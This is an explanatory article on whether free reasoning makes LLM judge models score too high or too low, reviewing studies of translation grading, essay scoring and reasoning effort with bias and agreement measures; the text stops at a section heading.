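# Does unconstrained reasoning make judge models overestimate scores?

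## What is a judge model, and what makes its score too high?

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Researchers also call the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), in which the judge J takes one or more candidate texts C and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a choice of the best candidate. Developers use judge models because many tasks have no single right answer that a program could check, and having human experts grade the outputs is slow and expensive.

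Judge models are most familiar from benchmarks. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests AI agents that write professional research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether each report satisfies the items of a rubric, a written list of criteria with rules for turning findings into a score. Judges also supply rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an AI agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward combines that grade with a rule-based check at a ratio of nine to one. Safety researchers use judges to look for bad behaviour. Anthropic has tested every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates a risky situation and a judge model scores the resulting transcript for misaligned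 behaviour.

A pointwise judge rates a single output on a scale, while a pairwise judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. The format affects the results. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) ran GPT-5 in both formats on the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Its pointwise scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and its pairwise verdicts tied on 3.9%. People still use pointwise scoring because some tasks require a measure of how good an output is as well as a ranking. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students among these tasks. A pairwise verdict only compares two outputs and doesn't rate either on a scale, so only a pointwise score can be too high.

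Many judge models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a score. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasoning written before the score can change it, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such models as graders of machine translation and reported an overestimation problem. The claim about unconstrained reasoning comes from this paper.

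### How tightly a prompt can bind the reasoning

Suppose a judge grades a museum's reply to a visitor, and the reply gives a wrong opening time and a wrong ticket price. The designer of the judge can leave it more or less freedom:

- Score only. The prompt ends with a line such as "Accuracy (score only):" and the judge returns "7".
- Free reasoning, then a score. The judge writes whatever analysis it likes before the number: "Friendly and complete, with some slips in the details. 7."
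- Free reasoning with a rubric in the prompt. The prompt now includes a rule, for instance to start at 10 and take off 3 points for each factual error. The judge may still write "Friendly and complete, with some slips in the details. 7."
- Reasoning that must follow the rubric. The judge has to go through the criteria in order and derive the score from them: "Opening time wrong, minus 3. Ticket price wrong, minus 3. Score: 4."

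Unconstrained reasoning covers both of the middle cases, because in both the model chooses its own steps, length and criteria. The standard template in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) allows unconstrained reasoning. It names three qualities to rate, leaves space for step-by-step analysis, and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

Designers can enforce the last and strictest case in several ways. By default, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) runs the judge once for each rubric item and requires an explanation followed by a verdict of met or not met. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a stricter system that converts the rubric into a fixed specification, ties each score to evidence, and adjusts the results to match human score boundaries. The paper lists "rubric execution drift" among the recurring failures of judge models.

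### Bias, rank correlation and agreement

Overestimation means a score above the human reference score for the same item. A claim of overestimation is clearer if it states what the judge overestimated. A grader that finds too many errors in a translation overestimates the errors and, if errors lower the score, underestimates the quality. In a safety test that scores misconduct, a score that is too high makes the tested model look worse than it is.

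Signed bias measures overestimation directly. For n items with judge scores J and human scores H,

bias = (1/n) Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ).

A positive value means the judge is lenient, and a negative value means it is severe. Rank correlation measures something else, namely whether judge and human put the items in the same order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Exact agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives as a basic measure, is the share of items on which the two results are the same.

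The three can disagree completely. Here two invented judges grade five items on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Item | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Signed bias | | +1 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 1 | −1 |
| Exact agreement | | 0% | 20% |

Judge A ranks the items perfectly but is off by one point on every score. Judge B has no bias and agrees with the human more often, but it is useless. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, would also give Judge A a perfect 1, because the formula subtracts each grader's average. Correlations alone therefore can't show whether scores rose or fell. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), an early comparison of prompt styles, has this limitation. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate the same texts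 with a bare score, with analysis before the score, and with an explanation after it, and they compared the results only by correlation.

Whether Judge A's extra point does harm depends on how the scores are used. If one judge grades everything, the point cancels out when comparing the five items or the averages of two systems. It does not cancel out with a pass mark of 7, where the human passes two items and Judge A passes three. The same problem arises each time a judge decides whether an AI agent may take its next step, as in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026). The extra point also makes absolute claims wrong, such as "the average answer scores 6.6 out of 10" when the human average is 5.6.

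When a judge's scores are used as training rewards, a uniform offset can cancel out. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of rubric-based training, used GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales each reward against the group. If the five items above were answers to one prompt, subtracting the group average would leave −2.6, −1.6, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 for both the human scores and Judge A's, so the uniform offset would disappear. An offset that favours some answers over others, such as long ones, would remain and teach the model to write that kind of answer.

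Leniency can also spoil a ranking at the top of the scale. Two answers that deserve 9 and 10 both get 10 from Judge A, so their order is lost. Ties make it harder to pick the best answer, whatever causes them. In Landesberg's main test, the judge used only about twenty distinct values and tied on roughly two thirds of comparisons. When it picked the best of four answers, its improvement over a random pick was just 21% of what perfect choice would have achieved, partly because of the ties and partly because it ranked answers to the same prompt poorly.

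All of these measures depend on which humans the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from two human panels. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Signed bias has the same weakness, because whether a judge looks lenient or severe may depend on how strictly the humans grade.

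### Twelve judges and 219 points

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of how far judges differ in the level of their scores. It tested twelve models from four providers on 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of those models on 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP corpus. Each judge scored every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores. A limit of 100 tokens per response left the judges no room to reason first, so the results describe score-only judges and cannot show what a chain of thought would change.

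The analysis borrows a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of an essay from the habits of whoever grades it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ.

The left side is the log-odds that an essay gets score category k instead of the category below. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the skill being assessed, ρ an effect of the repetition, and τₖ the threshold for category k. A judge with a high α is less likely to give an essay the higher category, whatever the essay's quality.

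Severity varied widely among the judges. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored on average 30 points above the human reference and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the most and least severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. Some of that gap arises because the range among eleven graders tends to be wider than the difference between two, but the standard deviation of severity among the judges was still 8 to 15 times what the human pairs imply.

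Correlations with the human scores did not reveal this. All twelve fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both reached 0.53, although their average scores were 149 points apart, and the judge with the highest correlation, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 147 points too low on average. This is possible because adding or subtracting a constant does not change a correlation, as the table above shows. A third statistic, quadratically weighted kappa, falls when a judge's scores are too high or too low overall, but it also falls for other reasons and does not show the direction of the error.

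This is a practical problem because people usually check a judge by correlation. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) describes correlation with a chosen reference as the typical last step in setting up a judge, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn et al., 2026) makes a similar observation about earlier research. *DRBench Pro* supports its final metrics with rank correlations against experts, which is reasonable for a benchmark that ranks agents but would not be enough for a pass mark. When Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average score with 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed. Repeating the scoring with the same judge did not improve accuracy, because the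 repeated scores mostly settled at the same wrong level.

Severity also isn't always a fixed amount that one can add back to the scores. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest, so judges that were severe overall still overestimated poor work. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the human scores contain errors and the essays that humans scored lowest will include some they scored too low. Sunkavalli repeated the check on the English essays, using one human's scores to sort them and the other's as the reference. The judges' scores were again closer to the middle on two of the four essay sets, but the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the opposite.

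The audit also looked for halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence sub-scores that are supposed to be separate. It measured halo by the leftover correlations between sub-scores. On the same English essays with the same sub-scores, the median judge showed less halo than the two humans, with 0.19 against their 0.36 and 0.47 on one essay set and 0.37 against their 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. The planned comparison had suggested the opposite, with averages of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained humans, but it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the humans. Sunkavalli treats the question of which group shows more halo as open. In a small test of a remedy, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate request.

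Only one of the twelve judges, Llama 3.3 70B, was lenient. The exact boundary between lenient and severe is uncertain because the Portuguese reference scores come from essay-correction websites that do not identify their graders. But the English essays had two trained raters each, and all eleven judges were severe on every English essay set. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also reports that instruction-tuned models tend to score essays lower than humans do. Judge models therefore do not generally inflate scores, at least on essays.

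Results differ on other tasks. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) measured signed error for five judges. Four scored too high, by 2.01% to 6.56%, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly too low (−1.12%). The method probably biases the results toward leniency. A single native speaker graded each answer and wrote penalties only for the errors they found, so a judge could raise the score by overlooking a listed error but could not deduct points for an error the human had missed.

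## What did the study behind the claim find?

Zhan and colleagues wrote that when a reasoning model grades translations, its unconstrained thinking "may lead to overestimated score". In their main experiments, the judges only listed the errors in a translation, and a fixed rule converted the list into a score, so the meaning of "overestimated" depends on that rule.

### From a list of errors to a score

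The rule comes from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme for grading translations in detail. The grader marks each stretch of text that contains an error, called an error span, and gives it a severity. Every severity has a fixed penalty, and the penalties add up:

score = −(25 × critical + 5 × major + 1 × minor + 0.1 × minor punctuation).

Suppose a German notice tells passengers that the ferry leaves at nine and that dogs must stay ashore. Two systems translate it into English:

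| Translation | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The ferry leaves at eight. Dogs must stays ashore." | Wrong time (major, 5), grammar (minor, 1) | −6 |
| "The ferry leaves at nine. Dogs must stay ashore." | None | 0 |

Zero is the highest possible score. If a judge model marks "ashore" in the second translation as awkward style, a minor error, the score drops to −1. The judge has then overestimated the number of errors and so underestimated the quality.

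Researchers sometimes report penalties without the minus sign. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) lists average penalty points for each translation system, so lower numbers are better. In that notation, the judge gives the clean ferry translation a 1 where the human gives a 0, so the judge's score is too high even though its assessment is too harsh.

### The judges, the prompt and the data

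Zhan and colleagues reused the human grades from the WMT24 metrics shared task, a yearly competition in which automatic graders are compared with human ones. Freitag and colleagues' paper reports the competition's results. The data cover translations from English into German, English into Spanish and Japanese into Chinese, with around 20 translation systems per language pair. Professional translators graded the German and Chinese output, and four experienced annotators graded the Spanish. The grades cover between 486 and 622 segments per language pair, many of them several sentences long.

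Zhan and colleagues used four reasoning models as judges. The largest was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, followed by QwQ-32B. The other two, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, were distilled from R1, which means they learned to reason by imitating its output. The researchers chose models whose reasoning they could read, and checked that the human grades came out after the models' training data ended, so the judges couldn't have memorised them. Each judge graded the translations in three set-ups: with the source text, with a human reference translation, and with both.

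The prompt adapts one that Kocmi and Federmann (2023) wrote for GPT-4 in *GEMBA-MQM*. It lists the MQM error categories, including accuracy, fluency, style and terminology, with subtypes such as omission and punctuation. It also defines three levels of severity. Critical errors inhibit comprehension, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the meaning understandable, and minor errors don't disrupt the flow or inhibit comprehension. The prompt also includes three worked examples of finished error lists.

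The prompt therefore already contained most of a rubric, except for the penalties, which the rule applied afterwards. It gave no instructions about reasoning. Kocmi and Federmann had designed it for a single step, in which the model goes straight to the error list. A reasoning model could first check the categories in any order, reconsider a phrase any number of times and stop at any point. In these experiments "unconstrained" describes the reasoning, so the results can't show how a judge behaves without a rubric.

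The prompt's exact wording mattered little for the larger judge, QwQ-32B. Its average agreement with the human graders stayed between 68.1 and 68.3 points out of 100 across three paraphrases. Removing the worked examples lowered agreement from 68.3 to 67.6 when the judge saw only the source text and the translation.

### Two measures of agreement

That average combines two measures, which the competition also used. One of them, soft pairwise accuracy, compares whole translation systems. A judge does well on it if it is about as certain as the humans that one system beats another. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human grades gives a p-value, which is low if chance alone would rarely produce as large a lead as the one observed. The same test on the judge's grades gives a second p-value, and the judge's credit for the pair is one minus the difference between the two. If the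 human p-value is 0.02 and the judge's is 0.40, the credit is 0.62.

The second measure compares different translations of the same segment. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, defined it as

accuracy = (C + T) / N,

where N is the number of pairs, C the number that judge and human rank the same way, and T the number that both call a tie. Some automatic graders almost never give two translations exactly the same score, which would put them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added a step called tie calibration. It searches for the threshold that gives the grader its best accuracy and treats any smaller difference in score as a tie.

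Both measures depend on comparisons between translations, so neither result would change if a judge took five points off every score. Freitag and colleagues chose them, and dropped Pearson's correlation from the 2024 competition, because people use automatic graders to rank translations much more often than to estimate absolute quality. Zhan and colleagues' main results therefore measure how well judges rank translations and don't show whether their scores are too high.

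### Scores that a constant judge would also get

Ties are common enough in this kind of data to set a floor for segment accuracy. A judge that gives every translation the same score ranks no pair correctly (C = 0) but matches every human tie, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that the humans tied. Deutsch and colleagues showed this with English–German data from 2022, in which human graders had tied 53% of the pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors. A constant scorer reached an accuracy of 0.534. No judge can score below the floor because tie calibration always allows a threshold wide enough to tie every pair.

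The floor for the 2024 data is known because the competition included two control graders, called sentinels, that never see the translation. One scores only the source text and the other only the reference. Every translation of a segment shares the same source and reference, so, as Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, point out, the sentinels predict nothing but ties within each segment. Their accuracies were 42.9% for German, 68.0% for Spanish and 43.5% for Chinese. These are the shares of human ties, and the same three numbers appear again and again in Zhan and colleagues' results:

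| Grader and what it saw | Average of all six results | German segments | Spanish segments | Chinese segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score (share of human ties) | – | 42.9 | 68.0 | 43.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, reference | 61.1 | 42.9 | 68.0 | 43.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, reference | 64.9 | 42.9 | 68.0 | 43.5 |
| QwQ-32B, source | 68.3 | 46.8 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, source | 68.8 | 47.4 | 68.0 | 46.8 |
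| xCOMET | 71.9 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 51.0 |

The table shows each reasoning model in its best set-up. The last row is xCOMET, a neural network trained on human error annotations. Across all set-ups, 26 of the 36 segment accuracies that Zhan and colleagues report for the four judges exactly equal the floor. These include every accuracy for the two distilled models and every reasoning model's accuracy on Spanish, including DeepSeek-R1's.

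Where the distilled models scored at the floor, calibration found no threshold that beat calling everything a tie, so by this measure their judgments of which of two translations of a paragraph was better added nothing. The models did not give every translation the same score, however. With references, the 8-billion-parameter judge reached 78.5 on soft pairwise accuracy for Spanish, well above the 58.0 of the sentinel that reads only the source, so its grades carried some information once averaged over hundreds of segments. The 7-billion-parameter judge, given only the source and the translation, scored 53.9, below the sentinel.

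False errors can push a judge down to the floor even when it finds the real ones. In this invented case, four systems translate the same sentence:

| Translation | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −6 |
| D | −5 | −5 |

The human ties three of the six pairs, so a judge that gives every translation the same score gets 50%. This judge catches the real error in D, but it also marks errors in B and C that the human did not. If calibration treats a difference of one point as a tie, the judge gets three pairs right: A and B tie, and both beat D. No other threshold does better, so its accuracy is also 50%. Harshness towards clean translations lowers this measure only when it is uneven. If the judge had taken the same number of points, fewer than five, off A, B and C for imaginary errors, it would have scored 100%.

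When Zhan and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, the segment accuracies of both small models did not change at all. They found this striking and took it as support for keeping the original template. The floor also explains this more simply, since both models were already at the lowest value the measure allows and none of the paraphrases raised their accuracy. For Spanish, the measure has almost no room above the floor, as the best grader in the whole competition reached 68.9%.

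Segment accuracy has weaknesses, so a low value isn't conclusive evidence of a bad judge. Dilanni and Deutsch note that it ignores the size of a difference. Breaking a tie by marking a false minor error lowers the value as much as ranking a disastrous translation above a perfect one. They also treated second and third rounds of human annotation as if they were automatic graders, using English–German data from 2023, and the humans ranked fifth and eighth, behind several machines.

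### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Some of the reasoning models have a general-purpose counterpart without the extra training in reasoning. Zhan and colleagues compared each such pair across languages and both measures, using significance tests to classify each result as a win, tie or loss. The reasoning models lost in nearly half of the settings. The rest includes ties as well as wins, and if both models score at the floor for segment accuracy, they can only tie.

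This is good evidence that training a model to reason doesn't reliably make it a better translation grader. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning itself, because the two models in each pair differ in their training as well as in whether they reason first. The comparison also measures only agreement, so lower agreement could come from grading too harshly, too leniently or erratically.

The results also depended on which texts the judges were given. The two larger judges did best with the source text alone, and the two distilled models did best with the human reference alone. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1 with the reference and 54.9 with the source. Zhan and colleagues suggest that only the stronger models can compare texts across languages well enough to use the source. They also point out that MQM graders work without a reference, so a judge that relies on one is doing a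 different task.

Zhan and colleagues counted the tokens (word pieces) and separate turns in each chain of thought. The median number of tokens was about the same for easy items as for hard ones, which the paper calls "overthinking" the easy ones. The one exception was items with very high or very low human scores, where judgments that matched the human's took more tokens than judgments that did not. QwQ-32B's chains were the longest, although DeepSeek-R1 agreed slightly better with the humans.

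### Adding a second scorer

A model can also replace the rule that turns a judge's error list into a score. The model receives the translation with the errors marked and assigns a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means perfect meaning and grammar. When QwQ-32B rescored its own error lists, it did no better than the rule, averaging 68.1 compared with 68.3, and each judgment took considerably more computation.

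Zhan and colleagues then gave the lists to another model, Qwen-2.5 32B. The results were close to Qwen-2.5's results when it graded alone. Significance tests between the two set-ups did not clearly show how much the reasoning model had contributed, so any improvement may have come from Qwen-2.5. The same caution applies to any pipeline that passes a judge's reasoning to another model for a final score, unless that model is also tested alone.

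### Which way the judges erred

Zhan and colleagues address overestimation most directly when discussing this second scorer. They report "a persistent overestimation issue" and explain that the judge still found errors in segments that human annotators considered error-free. An error-free translation gets the top score, 0 under the rule or 100 on the rescoring scale, so a judge that disagrees with the annotators about these segments can only score them lower. The judges overestimated the errors and were therefore too severe, like most of the essay judges that Sunkavalli measured.

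A judge could score translations with errors too high or too low, because it can mark false errors in clean text and still miss real ones elsewhere. Suppose the ferry judge marks "ashore" as an error in the clean translation, and in the flawed one marks the grammar error but misses the wrong departure time. It gives the clean translation −1 instead of 0 and the flawed one −1 instead of −6. Its average signed bias is +2, so it is lenient overall even though it is too harsh on the clean text.

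The paper doesn't report a signed bias in its text or tables. It plots score distributions for the two ways of scoring, for QwQ-32B before and after the proposed remedial training, and for each language pair separately, but the captions don't give the direction of the error. The text says the training reduced overestimation particularly for segments without errors, which again fits a judge that was too harsh. Nothing in the wording supports the more natural reading of "overestimated score", that reasoning made the judges too generous.

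The human grades also make general leniency unlikely, at least for Spanish. A judge can be lenient only about errors that exist, so its average leniency can't exceed the average human penalty. According to Freitag and colleagues, the Spanish translations averaged between 0.12 and 1.52 penalty points per segment, not counting one outlier excluded from the comparison. For the best system, GPT-4, a judge that found no errors would be too lenient by 0.12 points per segment, while one that added a single false minor error to every segment would be too severe by one point. German and Chinese leave more room for leniency, with averages from 1.2 to 6.6 points.

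Some of the harshness may come from the scoring rules rather than from reasoning, because the judges' rules differed from the humans' in two ways that would make an ordinary model harsh as well. First, the human scheme reserves the 25-point penalty for text too garbled to annotate, and when the Spanish annotators marked an error as critical, the organisers counted it as major, for 5 points. The judges could label any error critical if it inhibited comprehension, at 25 points each. A judge that labelled the wrong ferry time critical would score the flawed translation −26, against the human's −6. Second, human graders of the German and Chinese translations could mark purely subjective objections as neutral, for 0 points. The judges' prompt had no neutral level, so a judge with a quibble about style had to drop it or deduct points for it.

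Ordinary models also marked errors in correct translations before anyone used reasoning models to judge translations. Kocmi and Federmann found that with an earlier version of their prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of all the errors it marked under "locale convention", a category for things like date and currency formats. In one case, a model given that prompt marked the word "euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price. When they removed the category, about half of those errors reappeared in other categories.

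Some of the extra errors the judges flagged may be real. Only one professional rater annotated each German and Chinese segment, so "error-free" means that this rater found nothing to mark.

The agreement results can't settle the question, because they barely respond to changes in the overall level of the scores. Zhan and colleagues replaced the penalties of 25, 5 and 1 with 3, 2 and 1. This moved the score of a translation with one critical error from −25 to −3, yet average agreement rose by only 0.23 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 for QwQ-32B, and fell by 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They present this as a sign that the rule is robust, which is fair for ranking. It also means a judge could score such a translation 20 points too harshly with hardly any effect on average agreement.

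The cause of the overestimation is less certain than the overestimation itself. In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues attribute it to "issues with scoring mechanisms". They link it to unconstrained thinking only later, when explaining the motivation for their training method, and they hedge the link with "may". No experiment in the paper varies how much one judge thinks and then checks whether its scores rise or fall. The token counts are even slight evidence against this link. Wrong judgments on the best translations used fewer tokens than right ones, but they should have used more if long reasoning led judges to invent errors in good translations. That is only a correlation, and a judge may think longer about a translation for reasons that also affect how accurately it judges. The comparison with ordinary models could have tested the idea more directly if the paper had reported how far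 each model's scores lay above or below the human ones.

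## Does reasoning before scoring raise the score?

To test whether reasoning raises scores, researchers need to have the same judge score the same items with and without reasoning first. Few studies do this and also report the average scores. Many more show that a judge scores too high or too low without showing whether reasoning is the cause.

### Reasons first or score first

In an early experiment, *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) varied the order of the judge's output. It asked four OpenAI models to rate 25 sets of dialogues written by language models. Each set held four to six dialogues with at least one kind of flaw, such as repetition or a contradiction. The prompt asked for a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score. Each model rated each set ten times with each prompt.

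These are the mean scores of three of the models for one of the two output formats:

| Output requested | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 (1106 preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 4.03 | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 4.66 | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.78 | 5.34 | 7.54 |

On a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), the older GPT-4 gave the dialogues an average of 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with the reasons first, although the reasons themselves were similar. The higher average doesn't support the claim that reasoning inflates scores, because it means GPT-4 judged the dialogues about two points more harshly. It is unknown whether those judgments were too harsh, because Chen and colleagues deliberately did not compare the scores with human ones.

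The newer GPT-4 was an exception. Its scores were high in every version, and putting the reasons first lowered them slightly. The scores rose by almost a point between the first two rows of the table, but reasoning can't be the cause, because in both rows the model writes the score before any reasons. The likely cause is that the second prompt also asked the model to "point out the issues". A study that compares a score-only prompt with a reasoning prompt may therefore partly measure the effect of the extra instructions. Swapping the order of score and reasons avoids this problem because both prompts contain the same words.

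Chen and colleagues conjecture that the order matters because a model that gives its score last can draw on the reasons it has already written. A failure analysis in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) fits this explanation. Models' scores consistently matched their reasons when they wrote the analysis first, but not always when they rated the dialogue first.

This explains how reasons can change a score but not why the scores became harsher. Five special rules in the prompt may have caused that. For example, the judge had to consider the number of issues before their impact, and give more weight to aspects with significant issues instead of averaging across all aspects. Both rules favour a harsher score. Chen and colleagues removed the rules for one set of dialogues, with 50 trials per version, and found that most scores fell and the differences between the versions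 became less pronounced. They show this in a plot and give no averages. Writing the reasons first may simply have helped the models apply harsh rules, but a single set of dialogues is weak evidence for that.

A more recent experiment found that reasoning raised a judge's scores. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026) had GPT-5.1 grade questions for a statistics course on a scale of 1 to 3, either directly or after writing a rationale. One criterion was openness, or how much freedom a question gives the student in answering. The judge scored openness too low on average, with a signed bias of −0.66 when it scored directly and −0.37 when it wrote a rationale first. With a revised rubric, the bias went from −0.22 to −0.05. Under both rubrics, the higher scores were closer to the human ones.

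The two experiments had opposite results, probably because the judges were looking for different things. Chen and colleagues' prompts asked the judges to look for problems, and one format asked them to include problems in their reasons too. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the judge had marked questions as closed because they seemed to have one standard answer. The rationale prompt then required it to list the different ways a student could plausibly answer, which produced evidence that the questions were open. On depth, where the judge already had almost no bias, the rationale raised scores by only 0.06 and 0.03 points.

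Tseng and colleagues compare scoring with and without a rationale under each rubric, but their rationale followed prescribed steps, so the result does not describe unconstrained reasoning. The two conditions may also cover different questions. With the first rubric, the reported percentages fit 61 questions (or a multiple of 61) for direct scoring and 54 (or a multiple of 54) for scoring after a rationale, so part of the rise could come from dropped questions.

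### More effort with the answer key in hand

Current reasoning models have an effort setting, so researchers can vary how much a model reasons without changing the prompt. Lin (2026) did this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. The questions cover eight subjects and call for short answers, essays or drawings, which the models described in words.

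The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high effort. The same six configurations wrote the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers to check both ends of the scale. Each configuration graded all eight sheets three times, which produced 3,456 grades.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam papers. The full rubric consisted of the official answer and a list of criteria with defined levels, and the judge picked one level for each criterion. Six questions had no published criteria, and eight had no official answer.

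Raising the graders' effort from low to high increased the average grade Luna gave by 0.001 of full marks and the average Sonnet 5 gave by 0.004. On a 25-point essay, the larger increase is a tenth of a point. The average grades from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed with effort either. The graders could detect differences in quality, since Luna's own answers earned 0.143 of full marks more when it wrote them at high effort.

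More reasoning effort made the judges' grades more consistent but didn't change the average. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, its grades had a standard deviation of 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. For Sonnet 5, the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.026.

Lin then used twelve of the questions to test whether the rubric explained this result. When the judges had the official answer but not the criteria and levels, their grades rose by 0.016 of full marks. When they also lacked the official answer, their grades rose by 0.074, and effort began to matter. Luna's grades differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

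The rubric therefore seems to explain much of the null result, and Lin attributes most of its effect to the official answer. A judge given the official answer mainly has to compare the student's answer with it, which takes little reasoning. The effects of the official answer and the criteria are not fully separated, though, because three of the twelve questions had no official answer. For those three, removing the criteria alone left the judge with only the question and the student's answer.

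The ablation also counts against the idea that free reasoning inflates scores. Judges without any rubric were too generous by the standard of the full rubric, but the judge that reasoned less was further off (a distance of 0.143, versus 0.114 for the one that reasoned more). More reasoning probably removed some of the inflation, though this is an inference because the distances don't distinguish grades that were too high from grades that were too low.

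Lin's main result has limits. The lowest setting was low effort, so a short chain of thought may change the score while a longer one adds nothing further. The average grade was already about 0.87 of full marks, which left little room for inflation. No human graded the answers, so the study can show that effort did not change the grades but not that the grades were correct.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also found no such effect in ten reasoning models. Here too, the judges had the official answers when they decided whether 600 responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, were correct. Leniency was defined as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. It differed by an average of 2.3 percentage points between low and medium reasoning effort, which was not statistically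 significant. The prompt had a much larger effect, with leniency at 81.3% for a minimal prompt and 52.4% for a long one with detailed instructions, examples and a step-by-step procedure.

These percentages sound larger than their effect on the scores. If a judge makes errors on a share e of the answers and has leniency L, it overstates the share of correct answers by

e × (2L − 1).

The judges were wrong on 3.5% of the answers on average. At that error rate, a leniency of 81.3% overstates the share of correct answers by about 2.2 percentage points, and a leniency of 52.4% by about 0.2 points. The 2.3-point shift in leniency that came with effort would change the measured share of correct answers by less than 0.2 points. The reference labels came largely from the judges themselves, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted any verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups shared, so an error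 common to nearly all of them would not have been counted.

In the same paper, Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, without an answer key, and calculated the signed bias of these ratings against human ratings. But they varied effort only in the task with an answer key. Their results and Lin's main experiment therefore don't show whether more reasoning raises or lowers scores when the judge has to rely on its own standards.

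Other studies vary the reasoning but report only agreement with humans, which can hide an overall rise or fall in scores. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs twice, with roughly four times as much reasoning the second time. It agreed with the reference on 84% of the proofs both times, but ten of its decisions changed, so five must have become right and five wrong. All ten could still have changed from pass to fail, which would have lowered the pass rate by five percentage points without affecting agreement.

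### Generous judges

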